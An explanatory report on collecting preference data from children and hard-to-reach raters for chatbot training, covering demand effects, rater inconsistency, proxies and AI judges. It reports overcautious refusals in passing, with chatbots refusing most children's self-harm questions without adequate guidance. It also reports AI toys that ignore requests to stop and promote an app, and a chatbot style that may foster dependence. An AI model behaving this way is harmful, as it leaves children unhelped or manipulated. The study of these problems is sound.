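Suppose a company wants to know how its chatbot should answer when an eight-year-old asks why the moon changes shape. One answer explains it in three sentences. The other gives a shorter explanation and suggests trying it with a ball and a lamp. An adult first checks that both are correct and safe.

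The child practises by choosing between ice cream and broccoli, then hears two answers, an explanation and an experiment, in the same voice, each with its own picture. Half the children hear the explanation first, and the rest hear the experiment first. The child puts a sticker on the picture for the answer they prefer, or on a third picture that means "I can't choose", and can say why. Five or six comparisons are probably enough for one session.

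The sticker doesn't show whether the child liked either answer. To find out, the collector can use a question from the Again Again table, which Read and Horton describe as a companion to the Smileyometer. The collector asks whether the child would like to do something again, and the child answers yes, maybe or no.

Someone who did not build the chatbot should run the session, since children may not want to disappoint a person who built it. Parents can also influence children's answers. Durham University (2026) lets parents watch its studies but asks them not to help, and explains that seemingly wrong answers are as informative as right ones.

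### Two studies that asked children about AI

Children can also help decide what a good answer is. In *If anybody finds out you are in BIG TROUBLE*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) worked with 37 children aged 9 and 10 at an American school. In the first of three one-hour sessions, the children wrote stories and drew pictures about how AI could help them. The researchers used these to build six chatbots, for cooking, homework, sports, games, songwriting and theatre. In the second session, the children tried the chatbots and discussed when human judgment would be better. In the third, they wrote their own criteria and rated each chatbot best, average or worst.

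The children's criteria included accuracy, speed, clarity, creativity and friendliness. Several overlap with the criteria NVIDIA gave its adult raters, but the children applied them differently. One found a six-paragraph answer hard to understand, and another called long paragraphs "very intimidating". They also disagreed about the same output, and averaging their ratings would have hidden this. One child praised a chatbot's original designs, while another found its response bland and lacking in cultural references.

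The sessions also show how much the question can affect the answer. A girl the researchers call Ava first imagined an AI that did her homework so that she had time for hobbies. In the next session, when the class discussed the drawbacks, she said that she wouldn't get any practice. She may have meant both, but someone who asked her only which homework helper was more appealing would have learned about her wish for free time and missed her concern about practice.

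The study was a pilot in two classrooms at one school. The children worked in groups of five or six, so they may have influenced each other. The study is better evidence that children can produce useful criteria than it is of what most children want.

For younger children, play can reveal things a rating task would miss. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) held two sessions with eight children aged 6 to 11 and three talking AI toys. The children played freely, noted likes, dislikes and ideas on sticky notes, and completed comic strips about what might happen next. If a child preferred not to write, an adult wrote down what they said. The researchers also filmed the sessions and kept the toys' conversation logs.

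The children were curious about the toys and asked them about their birthdays, favourite colours and friends. They soon became frustrated. The toys switched off only when someone said "go to sleep", so "go to bed" didn't work. One boy said a toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". Others complained that a toy was advertising when it told them to use the company's app.

A developer could easily misread the conversation logs. A child who tells the toy to stop five times produces a long conversation, and software that treats long conversations as a sign of enjoyment would reward the toy for not stopping. Laughter can also be misleading, since one boy cheered when he found a sum the toy couldn't do. The films and discussions helped the researchers interpret the logs.

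The comics let children respond to situations that would be unkind to create in real life. In one, a toy reveals a child's secret to the family. One boy drew himself throwing the toy in the bin, while a girl wanted it to apologise and decided not to tell it any more secrets. These drawings can suggest which behaviours to test, but they don't record a choice between two outputs. The eight children already knew the adult researchers and were used to design sessions, so a new group might say less.

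### Private questions in Ugandan schools

Some children won't say what they think in front of an adult. A 2019 study in 40 Ugandan primary schools tested whether recorded questions helped. Assessors interviewed 442 third-grade pupils face to face, while another 412 answered recorded questions on their own, using headphones and a tablet. The pupils were about ten years old on average.

The two groups gave favourable answers about school life at almost the same rate, 72% face to face and 71% with headphones. But 77% of those using headphones reported at least one experience of sexual violence in the past term, compared with 43% of those who spoke to an assessor. The gap appeared for both boys and girls. Girls using headphones also gave less favourable answers about their own confidence and social skills, 61% compared with 67% face to face.

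The researchers had chosen both groups at random from the same schools, so privacy probably explains much of the difference. However, the interviewed pupils had heard the questions the year before. Some pupils may also have misunderstood the recordings, since 47% of those using headphones said they were orphans, while parents or guardians reported that 17% of the interviewed pupils were. The difference in who answered could account for much of that gap. The questions in each survey also measured their topics poorly under both methods.

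This is good evidence that ten-year-olds can complete a private spoken survey, and that privacy may change their answers on sensitive subjects. No one has tested whether privacy also affects how children or adults choose between chatbot answers. Questions about bullying or family problems would be a good first test, since a child might choose the answer an adult would approve of.

Before starting, the assessors explained the questions, asked each pupil for assent and told them that counsellors were at the school. They also said they would report any immediate danger. Anyone asking children about such topics needs the same arrangements, because a child may reveal abuse while explaining a simple choice.

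### ChildEval's imaginary children

Collecting preferences from real children takes time, and some developers have used invented ones. *ChildEval* (Luo, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots follow the preferences of children aged 3 to 6. It includes 29,000 child profiles and about 46,000 preferences on subjects such as music, science, food and play.

Luo and colleagues state that their data is synthetic and that no children took part. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote the child profiles and then two preferences for each, in the first person and in a childlike style. Software removed near-duplicates. The model also wrote conversations in which the imaginary child hinted at a preference over six to ten exchanges. The topics follow guidelines from China's Ministry of Education, so they reflect what adults think young children should learn and do.

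People checked 600 examples and agreed with the AI judge 89% of the time about whether an answer followed the stated preference. This supports the scoring method, but it doesn't show that any four-year-old holds the preference or would like the answer.

ChildEval is still useful for measuring whether a chatbot remembers a child's stated preferences, such as a dislike of loud music, after the conversation has moved to another topic. The models often failed to do this, and training a small model on the data improved its scores. But a developer who used the dataset to decide what children like would be training a model on preferences that another model generated.

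Luo and colleagues chose synthetic data partly because collecting young children's conversations on a large scale raises serious privacy and ethical problems. Checking a dataset requires much less data from children. Even 30 preschoolers choosing between pairs of short answers could show whether some of the invented preferences are badly wrong.

### When a child's choice conflicts with safety or learning

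Children sometimes prefer an answer that adults think is bad for them. The most direct evidence comes from *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), which recruited 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. Everyone read two conversations in which a chatbot helped a student whose ideas had been ignored by classmates. In one, the chatbot was warm and personal, and said it cared and was always there to listen. In the other, it was supportive but more factual, and said that AI doesn't experience feelings.

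| Preferred style | Children | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and personal | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Factual, with a reminder that it is AI | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally good | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These figures leave out people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot, including 31 of the children. If a developer drops the ties and applies the Bradley–Terry formula, the warm style leads by about 1.6 points among children and 0.6 among parents. Training on either group's choices would therefore push a chatbot towards the warm style, more strongly with the children's.

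According to their parents, children who preferred the warm style had poorer family relationships than those who preferred the factual one. These children also reported more stress and anxiety. Kim and colleagues worry that the children most attracted to a warm chatbot may be the most likely to become emotionally dependent on it.

A serious argument for protection is that a child can judge which reply feels better now but may not foresee the effect of relying on a chatbot for months. A company that trains on children's choices could unintentionally make its product more attractive to lonely children. Those who favour protection therefore want adults to set the standard. In *CAREBench* (2026), for example, parents compared answers and judged whether they were safe and suitable for an adolescent.

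However, the study doesn't show that the warm style harms anyone. On an anxiety scale where the average is 50, the children who preferred the warm style scored 51, while the roughly 35 children who preferred the factual style scored an unusually low 45. Participants read only one pair of conversations, in which the student's lines differed as well as the chatbot's, and nobody followed the children over time. More than half the parents also chose the warm style, so this isn't a simple split between adults and children.

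Supporters of participation argue that children notice problems adults miss, such as the toys that wouldn't stop talking. Children may also want the protection adults assume they'll reject. One boy in the 2025 classroom study asked for a reminder of how to do long division instead of the answer, "because that would be cheating". The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child supports both sides, since it makes a child's best interests a primary consideration and also gives weight to children's views according to their age and maturity. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

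Adult standards can also fail children, because an answer that looks cautious can still leave a child in danger. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) used an AI judge to score chatbot answers to questions that 7- to 11-year-olds might ask. About 84% of the answers about self-harm refused to help and gave too little guidance. Of 65 answers to questions in which a parent or relative might be causing harm, about a quarter told the child to turn to a parent or relative without excluding the one who might be responsible.

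The best approach is to let adults with relevant expertise remove unsafe or false answers, and then let children choose among the rest. Children's votes should count heavily in judging length, humour, examples and how easily a conversation ends, but they shouldn't decide whether a chatbot reveals how to hide self-harm. Adults should have to give a reason for each removal, because otherwise they could cite safety to exclude anything they find silly.

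The warm chatbot is a harder case because its style is neither clearly unsafe nor just a matter of taste. A developer could write a third version that keeps the kindness, drops the promise to always be there, and says clearly that it is an AI. If children like it nearly as much as the original, the conflict mostly disappears. If they strongly prefer the original, the developer should study its effects over several months before training on that preference.

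The collector can ask children to choose a homework helper before they start and again after they have tried a similar problem alone. A child who first picks the chatbot that gives answers may change their mind after finding that they can't solve the second problem without it.

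## Checking that an answer reflects a preference

A child who picks a different homework chatbot after trying a problem alone has learned something about the two. But people may also choose an answer to please the person asking, or only because the session requires them to press a button. These choices look the same as real preferences once recorded, so whoever collects the data has to build checks into the task.

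### Why help brings pressure

Most methods for people who can't give written feedback involve a helper, who prevents many mistakes, but the rater may answer to please the helper.

A demand effect is a shift in answers towards what the respondent thinks the asker wants. People who agree to take part in a study often hope it will succeed and try to be useful. They pick up small cues, such as the helper calling one answer "the new one" or smiling while it plays. A rater may also depend on the helper's organisation for medical care or paid work, and feel pressure even if the helper stays neutral. Headphones and private buttons can hide the choice, but not from a helper who has to press the button for the rater.

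### Two phones in Bangalore

In *Yours is Better!*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured this pressure directly in a field experiment in Bangalore, India. They interviewed 250 male auto rickshaw drivers, who typically had some high-school education and earned $5 to $10 a day, and 200 male students at an elite scientific institute.

The interviewer played a 21-second music video on each of two identical smartphones, then asked which looked better or whether they looked the same. She said that one phone used her new video player. That phone came first for a random subset of participants and second for the rest.

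Both interviewers were female graduate students. One was Indian, had grown up in the neighbourhood and spoke the local language, Kannada. The other was a white foreigner who had been in the city for about a month. The local interviewer translated between her and the drivers.

In the first experiment, 200 men saw exactly the same video on both phones:

| Participants and interviewer | Preferred the interviewer's phone | Preferred the other phone | Said they were the same | Ratio of preferences |
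|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, foreign interviewer with translator | 35 | 7 | 8 | 5.0 |
| Drivers, local interviewer | 19 | 9 | 22 | 2.1 |
| Students, foreign interviewer | 25 | 11 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Students, local interviewer | 24 | 14 | 12 | 1.7 |
| Everyone | 103 | 41 | 56 | 2.5 |

The overall preference for the interviewer's phone is far too large to be chance. The evidence that the foreign interviewer influenced drivers more is weaker, because the difference between ratios of 5.0 and 2.1 could be chance in groups this small.

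In the second experiment, one video was visibly worse, with a much lower resolution and half the frame rate. When the interviewer did not claim either phone, 38 of 50 drivers preferred the better video and four preferred the worse one. When the local interviewer claimed the phone showing the worse video, 29 drivers preferred the better video and 18 the worse. When the foreign interviewer did so, 19 preferred the better video and 27 the worse. This time the difference between the interviewers was just statistically significant. The 27 to 19 majority for the worse video could be chance, but a researcher who had used only the foreign interviewer would have missed the drivers' preference for the better video.

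People with higher social status were also influenced by who claimed a video. Among students, one of 50 preferred the worse video when nobody claimed it, and 10 of 50 did when the foreign interviewer claimed it. Most students still chose the better video, perhaps because they felt closer in status to the interviewers or knew more about technology.

The experiment can't show whether drivers responded to the foreigner's status, to the translator or to having two people in front of them. The effect may also differ elsewhere. Dell and colleagues point to research in rural Kenya suggesting that people there may treat outsiders with suspicion, which could have the opposite effect on their answers.

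Participants often gave detailed reasons for differences that did not exist. One student who had watched the same video twice praised the frame rate and resolution of the interviewer's player. Another participant said, "I've given you my honest opinion, so please don't be cross with me". Dell and colleagues conclude that many people really believed the interviewer's video was better. If so, privacy alone won't solve the problem, because someone who believes this will press the same button when nobody is watching. Hiding which item belongs to the interviewer addresses both this belief and politeness.

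Nobody has repeated this experiment with chatbot answers, though comparing two of them is a very similar task. Two decent answers about a baby's fever are probably harder to tell apart than a sharp video and a blurred one, so the helper could have more influence on the choice.

### The size of the effect in training

"Two and a half times as likely" could describe probabilities or odds. Dell and colleagues divided the number of people who preferred the interviewer's phone by the number who preferred the other, leaving out those who said "same". Their ratios are therefore odds, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts directly into score differences:

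- Everyone: ln(103/41) = 0.92
- Drivers with the foreign interviewer: ln(35/7) = 1.61

The videos were identical, so the correct gap is zero, and a reward model trained on these choices would learn a false one. Leaving out the "same" answers makes the gaps look larger, but they are still large, at 0.64 and 1.27, when those answers are split evenly between the two phones.

The same calculation for the second experiment gives the better video a lead of 2.25 among drivers when nobody claimed either phone. The lead falls to 0.48 with the local interviewer and to −0.35 with the foreign one, so training on the answers given to the foreign interviewer would favour the worse video.

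Collecting more answers in the same way does not remove bias caused by pressure in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate this bias for raters worn down by distressing material, but the same arithmetic applies to any such pressure. If a share f of the answers comes from people under pressure, and the pressure raises their chance of choosing an item by d, the overall chance rises by f × d, however many people answer. For example, if a fifth of raters are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the helper's answer, an even split becomes 53 to 47, a false gap of 0.12 in log-odds for that pair. Repeated over thousands of pairs, this gives one style of answer a steady advantage.

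The last stage of training can enlarge the gap. In the ideal case, a false gap multiplies the odds of the model producing the favoured answer by exp(gap / penalty), where the penalty is the strength of the rule that keeps the model close to its starting point. A gap of 0.92 multiplies the odds by 2.5 if the penalty is 1, and by 6.3 if it is 0.5.

### What people tell an interviewer from their own country

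The interviewer can also affect which problems people mention. In *Culture and International Usability Testing*, Vatrapu and Pérez-Quiñones asked 16 Indian graduate students at an American university to test a charity's website. The researchers had planted faults in it, such as missing links and background colours that carry religious or unlucky meanings in India. Eight students then discussed the site with an Indian interviewer and eight with an Anglo-American interviewer. Both interviewers asked the same questions.

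The students reported more problems, made more suggestions and gave more negative comments to the Indian interviewer. They rated the website higher and said less about culture when the American interviewed them. Two students mentioned the picture of Gandhi in the charity's logo to the Indian interviewer, and nobody mentioned it to the American.

There was only one interviewer of each nationality, so personality could explain the difference as much as nationality. The Indian interviewer also chatted with students about their home states and local Indian events, which may have relaxed them. Still, anyone who wants raters to say what is wrong with an answer should probably choose an interviewer from the rater's own community, ideally one with no connection to the product.

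### Answers without an opinion

Some raters have no preference to report. In the 1960s, a study of political opinion found that people who answered the same question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that AI feedback has the same problem. They distinguish four kinds of response:

- **An answer without an opinion:** the rater answers only because the task asks for an answer.
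- **A preference made up on the spot:** the rater responds to whatever the wording or setting brings to mind, and might answer differently tomorrow.
- **A measurement fault:** the rater misreads the item or misunderstands the scale.
- **A genuine preference:** the rater does favour one answer, perhaps only slightly.

The researchers looked for examples in PRISM, where some participants had rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and classified 25 as answers without an opinion and 14 as preferences made up on the spot. One participant rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

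The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases don't show how common the problem is. PRISM participants often rated several replies together, so a plain greeting may have scored 10 because a friendlier one was next to it.

*PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people in the United States rated how harmful various requests were, gives clearer evidence about wording. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that asked for much the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, one person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. The figure was 5% for a pair about bank executives' education, but 22% and 24% for pairs about computer security and nuclear reactors. Some raters may not have understood the technical terms, so inconsistent ratings could come from guessing at vocabulary as well as from having no opinion.

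The researchers then measured each rater's consistency by comparing how much their ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much random sets of their ratings varied. The more consistent half rated requests as more harmful than the other half did, by an average of 13 points out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues report that, with five raters at a time, filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts.

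That figure may overstate the effect of the filter. In the paper's appendix, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half judged them, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the headline figure seems to combine the two counts. The filter alone would have flipped about 11%, which is still a large change for a step that many collectors treat as routine cleaning.

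The result does not show that the filtered judgments were better. A careful rater may judge one request about self-harm to be protective and another dangerous, and the measure would count that difference as inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

### What a consistency filter can remove

People who find the format hard also give inconsistent answers. They may press the wrong button, forget their first answer or misunderstand a picture. A filter that drops inconsistent raters can therefore remove the people the collector worked hardest to reach.

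Suppose 50 of 100 raters read little, and a filter removes 20 of them and five of the others. The share of raters who read little falls from 50% to 40%. The 30 who read little and remain are probably the ones most used to phones and forms, so they may not represent the 20 the filter removed.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, income and other traits barely predicted inconsistency in PluriHarms. But those raters could all read English and use a rating scale, so the finding is only weak evidence that a filter for inconsistency would treat groups equally among people who are using recorded answers and picture buttons for the first time.

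Filters also remove people with real but weak preferences. Someone who would choose answer A 75% of the time has a 62.5% chance (0.75² + 0.25²) of giving the same answer twice. If the collector repeats four such pairs and requires the two answers to match on each, this person has a 15% chance of passing. Even someone who would choose A 95% of the time has a 67% chance. A person choosing at random passes about 6% of the time.

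Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats to judge each rater. At that rate, 15 repeats require roughly 190 to 300 items per person. Someone who can manage a dozen spoken comparisons in a visit will not supply that many. The collector should therefore pool repeats across the group to find faulty pairs and formats, and treat one person's inconsistency as a reason to offer help.

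### Six checks

Each check detects a different problem, so a collector needs several of them:

| Check | What the collector does | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice items | Pairs a sensible answer with an irrelevant one | Bad sound, confusing buttons, misunderstood instructions | Trouble that appears only with longer answers |
| Identical pairs | Plays the same answer twice and allows "no difference" | A habit of choosing one position, or a feeling that one must choose | Pressure that depends on the content |
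| Repeated pairs in reversed order | Asks again later with the answers swapped | Choices that depend on order or change from moment to moment | Steady pressure towards one answer |
| Hidden source | Keeps the origin of the answers from the rater and the helper | Bias towards the helper's product, by comparison with sessions where raters knew the source | A style that gives the source away |
| Second interviewer | Assigns raters at random to two different helpers | Answers that depend on who asks | Pressure that both helpers create |
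| Own words | Asks the rater to retell both answers and explain the choice | Misunderstood or forgotten answers | Sincere reasons made up afterwards |

Pairs of identical options are useful because any steady preference between the two must come from the task. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recalls a well-known experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. It is fairer to tell raters beforehand that the options in some pairs may be identical, so that they don't feel tricked.

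The collector can check whether hiding the source worked by asking each rater at the end which answer they thought was the helper's. If most raters guess correctly, something revealed the source.

Users' explanations of their choices need the most caution. Wu asked 50 people on Prolific to choose between written chatbot answers. After four of each person's 20 comparisons, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, described it as their choice and asked for a reason. People failed to point out the swap 91% of the time. One person had chosen a detailed answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

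Some people may have noticed and said nothing, and some of their reasons fit the original choice. But the experiment shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence that a recorded choice is right. The collector learns more by asking the rater to retell both answers before choosing, because the retelling shows whether the rater understood and remembered them.

### Working through a small dataset

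Suppose the health-advice service in central India tests its spoken task with 40 Gondi speakers who read little. The figures here are invented. A local Gondi speaker runs the session for 20 raters chosen at random, and a visiting engineer with a translator runs it for the other 20. Each rater hears two practice items, eight pairs of health answers and one pair of identical answers, then hears three of the eight pairs again in reversed order.

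On the practice items, 36 people choose correctly. The helpers check the sound and explain the buttons again for the other four, and two of them then succeed. The last two succeed with a version in which they point to an object for each answer. If the collector had dropped everyone who failed at first, the study would have lost four people who could do the task.

On the identical pair, 10 people report no difference, 9 choose the first recording and 21 choose the second. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, so people probably favour whichever answer they hear last. The collector keeps the order balanced and adds a reminder that "no difference" is an acceptable answer.

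The collector then turns to the three repeated pairs. To keep the example simple, everyone chose an answer both times.

| Repeated pair | Gave the same answer twice |
|---|---|
| Easy: one answer ignores the question | 37 of 40 |
| Moderate: one answer is more specific | 27 of 40 |
| Close: the same advice in a different order | 20 of 40 |

People choose consistently on the easy pair, where the difference is clear, which suggests they can use the format. When the answers are nearly the same, they are no more consistent than chance, and the best explanation is that most of them have no preference between the two. The collector should record that pair as a tie and keep the raters. If people picked the same answer twice far less than half the time, that would suggest they were choosing by position, because a person who always chooses the second recording never picks the same answer twice when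 the order is reversed.

Comparing the helpers reveals a problem that the repeats did not reveal. In one pair, people choose between the company's old style of answer and its new style, which asks the mother questions first. Nine of 20 people choose the new style with the local helper, compared with 15 of 20 with the engineer. The Bradley–Terry lead for the new style is −0.20 with the local helper and 1.10 with the engineer. Pooling the groups gives 0.41, which looks like a modest preference.

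With 20 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance. The collector listens to the session recordings and hears the engineer mention "our new version". The collector then tests the pair again with 40 new people, using helpers who don't know which answer is which, and keeps the pair out of the training data until those results arrive.

Looking at three individual raters helps to separate the possible causes:

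| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice items | Failed one | Passed both | Passed both |
| Easy pair, repeated | Changed answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| Close pair, repeated | Changed answer | Changed answer | Same answer |
| Position chosen | Always second | Varies | Varies |
| Retelling | Remembers only the last answer | Retells both correctly | Retells both correctly |
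| Explanation | "That one was clear" | "They say the same thing" | "Yours is more modern" |
| Second attempt | Steady with shorter answers and objects to point at | Still changes on the close pair | Chooses differently with a local helper and hidden source |
| Likely cause | Unsuitable format | No preference on that pair | Pressure to please |

A strict consistency filter would drop A and B and keep C, whose answers are the most misleading. The collector should instead replace A's first answers with those from the easier format, record B's close pair as a tie but keep B's other choices, and use only the answers C gave when the source was hidden.

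These diagnoses are tentative because each person gave so few answers. The second attempt is the most informative check because it changes one possible cause to see whether the answers change too. It takes perhaps ten more minutes per person, so a collector with little time should use it only with people who fail a practice item, change their answer on an easy pair or mention the helper in their explanation.

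## When someone else, or a model, answers for the group

All of those checks need the rater to be present. Often a proxy answers instead, such as a parent, an interpreter, a community organisation or an AI model. Parents are easy to reach and can spare a child an upsetting session. Interpreters let signers take part in a study whose materials haven't been filmed in sign language. Community organisations have expert knowledge of people's problems, and models are cheap. A proxy should be judged by how often it gives the answer the people themselves would have given, and the way to test this differs for each kind.

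### Parents

The evidence on how well parents answer for their children comes from health research, where both fill in the same questionnaire about the child's quality of life, covering things like walking, fears, friends and school. *Health-Related Quality of Life in Children with Acute Leukaemia* (2026), a review, concludes that children as young as five can answer reliably if the questionnaire suits their age. Agreement with their parents is moderate at best, and parents tend to report more problems than the children do, especially on emotional and social questions.

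Individual studies show how strongly agreement depends on the question. *Health-related quality of life in children with HIV/AIDS* (2026) compared 105 children in Nepal with their parents. *Disagreement between mothers' and fathers' rating of health-related quality of life* (2023) followed families of children with cancer, and *Health-Related Quality of Life in Kindergarten Children with Developmental Language Disorder* (2023) covered 53 children and their mothers. The table gives the intraclass correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement.

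| Questions about | HIV, Nepal | Cancer, mothers at diagnosis | Language disorder, mothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical abilities | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Emotions | 0.52 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| Friends | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| School | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.05 |

In the first two studies, parents did best on physical abilities, probably because they can see a child struggle with the stairs but rarely see the child in the playground. *Parent-child (dis)agreement in patient-reported outcomes in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (2026) found a similar pattern among 88 parent-child pairs, with agreement of 0.65 for physical and 0.50 for psychosocial quality of life, though the pattern did not hold for every outcome.

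Agreement also depends on which parent answers and when. In the cancer study, agreement on the total score at diagnosis was 0.80 for mothers and 0.56 for fathers. During treatment, mothers' agreement fell to 0.13 on emotions but was still 0.68 on physical abilities. The groups were small (35 mothers at diagnosis and 23 later), so the exact figures are uncertain.

A collector can't correct parents' answers by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, because parents sometimes give higher ratings than their children and sometimes lower ones. Mothers of the children with language disorder gave an average of 85.7 out of 100, while the children gave 72.4, the opposite of the pattern in the cancer review. *Elementary School-Aged Children's and Parents' Report of Health-Related Quality of Life* (2023) also found that parents gave higher ratings than younger children did, but similar ratings to older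 ones. Low agreement doesn't prove that the parents were wrong, since kindergarten children with a language disorder may have had trouble with the questions.

Averages can hide disagreement between parents and their own children. In *An observational study of patient versus parental perceptions* (2012), a study of children with chronic pain, parents' and children's average scores were mostly similar. Yet only 30% of parents came within 4.5 points of their own child's total score, and some differed by about 40 points.

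None of these studies covered chatbot answers. Liking one story more than another seems closer to a feeling than to a physical ability, so parents may well predict it poorly. To test this, the collector can ask a parent in another room which of two answers the child will choose, and then ask the child to choose. The parent should predict the child's choice rather than judge which answer is better, since a parent may have good reasons to want a different answer for the child.

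The parents' predictions then need to be more accurate than guessing the most common preference for every child. In the American study of chatbot styles, 67% of the children preferred the warm chatbot, so predicting "warm" for every child would have been right 67% of the time. A parent who does no better adds nothing as a stand-in, but may still be the best person to ask whether a topic would frighten the child.

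### Interpreters

An interpreter who only relays the outputs and the reply leaves the judgment to the Deaf user, but can still affect that judgment or how it is reported. Suppose an interpreter signs two Hindi answers about a baby with diarrhoea to a Deaf father. To keep up, the interpreter may shorten the longer answer and drop its warning about blood in the stool. The signing may follow Hindi word order, so that the father understands only part of it. If the interpreter signs both answers in the same manner, a cold answer and a kind one will look alike. When the interpreter voices the father's reply, the spoken version can also leave out what his facial expressions conveyed.

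Even if these losses favour neither answer, they make people look more indifferent than they are. Suppose 80% of Deaf parents would choose the first answer if they understood both, but the interpreting is clear enough only half the time and they guess the rest of the time. The first answer will then get 65% of the choices (half of 80% plus half of 50%). Its lead under the Bradley–Terry formula falls from 1.39 to 0.62, and asking more parents through the same interpreter won't correct the error.

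Chinese television shows how large such losses can be. In 2013, Liu Yanhong and three colleagues published a survey of sign language use among more than 10,000 deaf people. According to *Cripping AI*, fewer than 10% could fully understand interpreted broadcasts. Tang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Community-Driven Information Accessibility*, cite the same survey as finding that about 8% could "effectively" understand the interpreting in official TV news. Understanding effectively is a lower bar than understanding fully, so it is unclear exactly what the respondents reported. The two accounts also share a lead author, so each is only weak confirmation of the other.

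Both blame interpreters who sign in the order of spoken Chinese. Tang and colleagues give the example "Do you know that woman with long hair?" In Chinese Sign Language, a signer signs "woman", "hair" and "long", points to indicate her, and then signs "know" with a questioning face. An interpreter using Signed Chinese signs "you know that long hair woman" and adds a sign for the question mark. This version keeps every word but omits the pointing and the facial expression that marks the question.

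A 2021 commentary in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily describes other causes. Interpreters get no extra time to explain abstract terms, so they condense or omit material, and some invent signs on the spot. Broadcasters have also told them to look graceful and serious, which suppresses the facial expressions that carry meaning.

Later results are less extreme but still poor. In a 2021 survey reported in Sixth Tone's *Signs of Unity* (2024), fewer than 30% of deaf respondents could understand "most or all" of the interpreting on television news, and nearly 40% understood little or nothing. The two surveys used different questions, so they can't show whether interpreting improved.

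An experiment published in 2015 tested comprehension directly by showing 20 short news clips twice to 49 Deaf viewers and once to 20 hearing viewers, who followed the spoken Mandarin. The Deaf viewers understood less, and the interpreters' weak Chinese Sign Language may have been one reason. The written test questions may also have put the Deaf viewers at a disadvantage.

A rating session should go better than a broadcast because the rater can interrupt. *Cripping AI* describes interpreted conversation as joint work in which deaf people and interpreters ask each other for clarification, so the collector should allow time for this. A rater's polite acceptance is poor evidence that the interpreting worked, since many deaf people have dealt with bad interpreting all their lives. De Meulder, a deaf scholar quoted in the same paper, warns that they may see an avatar's signing as "another signing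 style they'll have to put up with".

The collector can measure how an interpreter affects raters' choices by randomly assigning half the raters to an interpreter and half to a video of a Deaf signer signing the same answers. If choices are closer to an even split with the interpreter, information is probably getting lost. If they lean more towards one answer than they do with the video, the interpreter may be favouring that answer without meaning to.

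Interpreters can judge whether a translation is accurate, but they are less suited to choosing in signers' place, because most learned to sign as a second language and don't depend on the translation themselves.

### Community organisations

Helpline staff have heard from hundreds of callers and can describe what women facing violence at home tend to ask, so no caller has to discuss the violence with a stranger. But the staff mostly hear from people with problems serious enough to call about, and they have views of their own. The organisations that advised Samiksha warned that they could not speak for users.

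People who work with a group every day can still misjudge it, as a 2011 survey cited by Sixth Tone suggests. In the survey, 80% of service providers, such as teachers and interpreters, thought China needed a standard sign language, while about 63% of deaf people supported one. These providers were not community organisations, and thinking a standard is needed is not quite the same as supporting one, but a gap of about 17 points is large for such a basic question.

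Experts from the community are better at finding faults. In Sixth Tone's *The Promise and Pitfalls of China’s AI Sign Language Interpreters* (2025), a Deaf professor describes advising a technology company on a signing avatar. The professor warned that it would not meet users' expectations, but the company did not fully act on the warning. The professor's team later translated the avatars' signing at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics back into Chinese and found that a significant amount of key information was missing or had changed. The avatars had been most popular with people outside the Deaf community.

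To test an organisation's predictions fairly, the collector can ask it, before anyone sees the results, to write down what share of people will choose each answer. The collector then asks people who weren't recruited through the organisation. If the organisation predicts 80% for an answer and 24 of 40 people (60%) choose it, the prediction was probably too high, since the margin of error is about 15 points either way. The same 60% from only ten people would be too uncertain to show that.

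### AI models as judges

A model can judge thousands of comparisons overnight, and can read distressing material so that people don't have to. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), a project by Microsoft and Karya, is the largest test of model judges in Indian languages. The team collected about 90,000 human judgments of answers from 30 language models in ten languages, and had GPT-4 judge the same answers.

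Native speakers wrote 20 questions per language: five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. One Kannada question asked why film actors rise in politics in neighbouring states but not in Karnataka. Karya's workers read the question and two answers on a smartphone, with the models' names hidden. They chose the better answer or declared a tie, and recorded a spoken reason. In a separate task, they scored single answers for language, quality and invented content. Three workers judged each item.

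The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If chance would produce 40% agreement, a kappa of 0.49 means two judges agree about 69% of the time.

| Questions | Comparing two answers: workers with each other | Comparing two answers: GPT-4 with workers | Scoring one answer: workers with each other | Scoring one answer: GPT-4 with workers |
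|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Local culture | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| All | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

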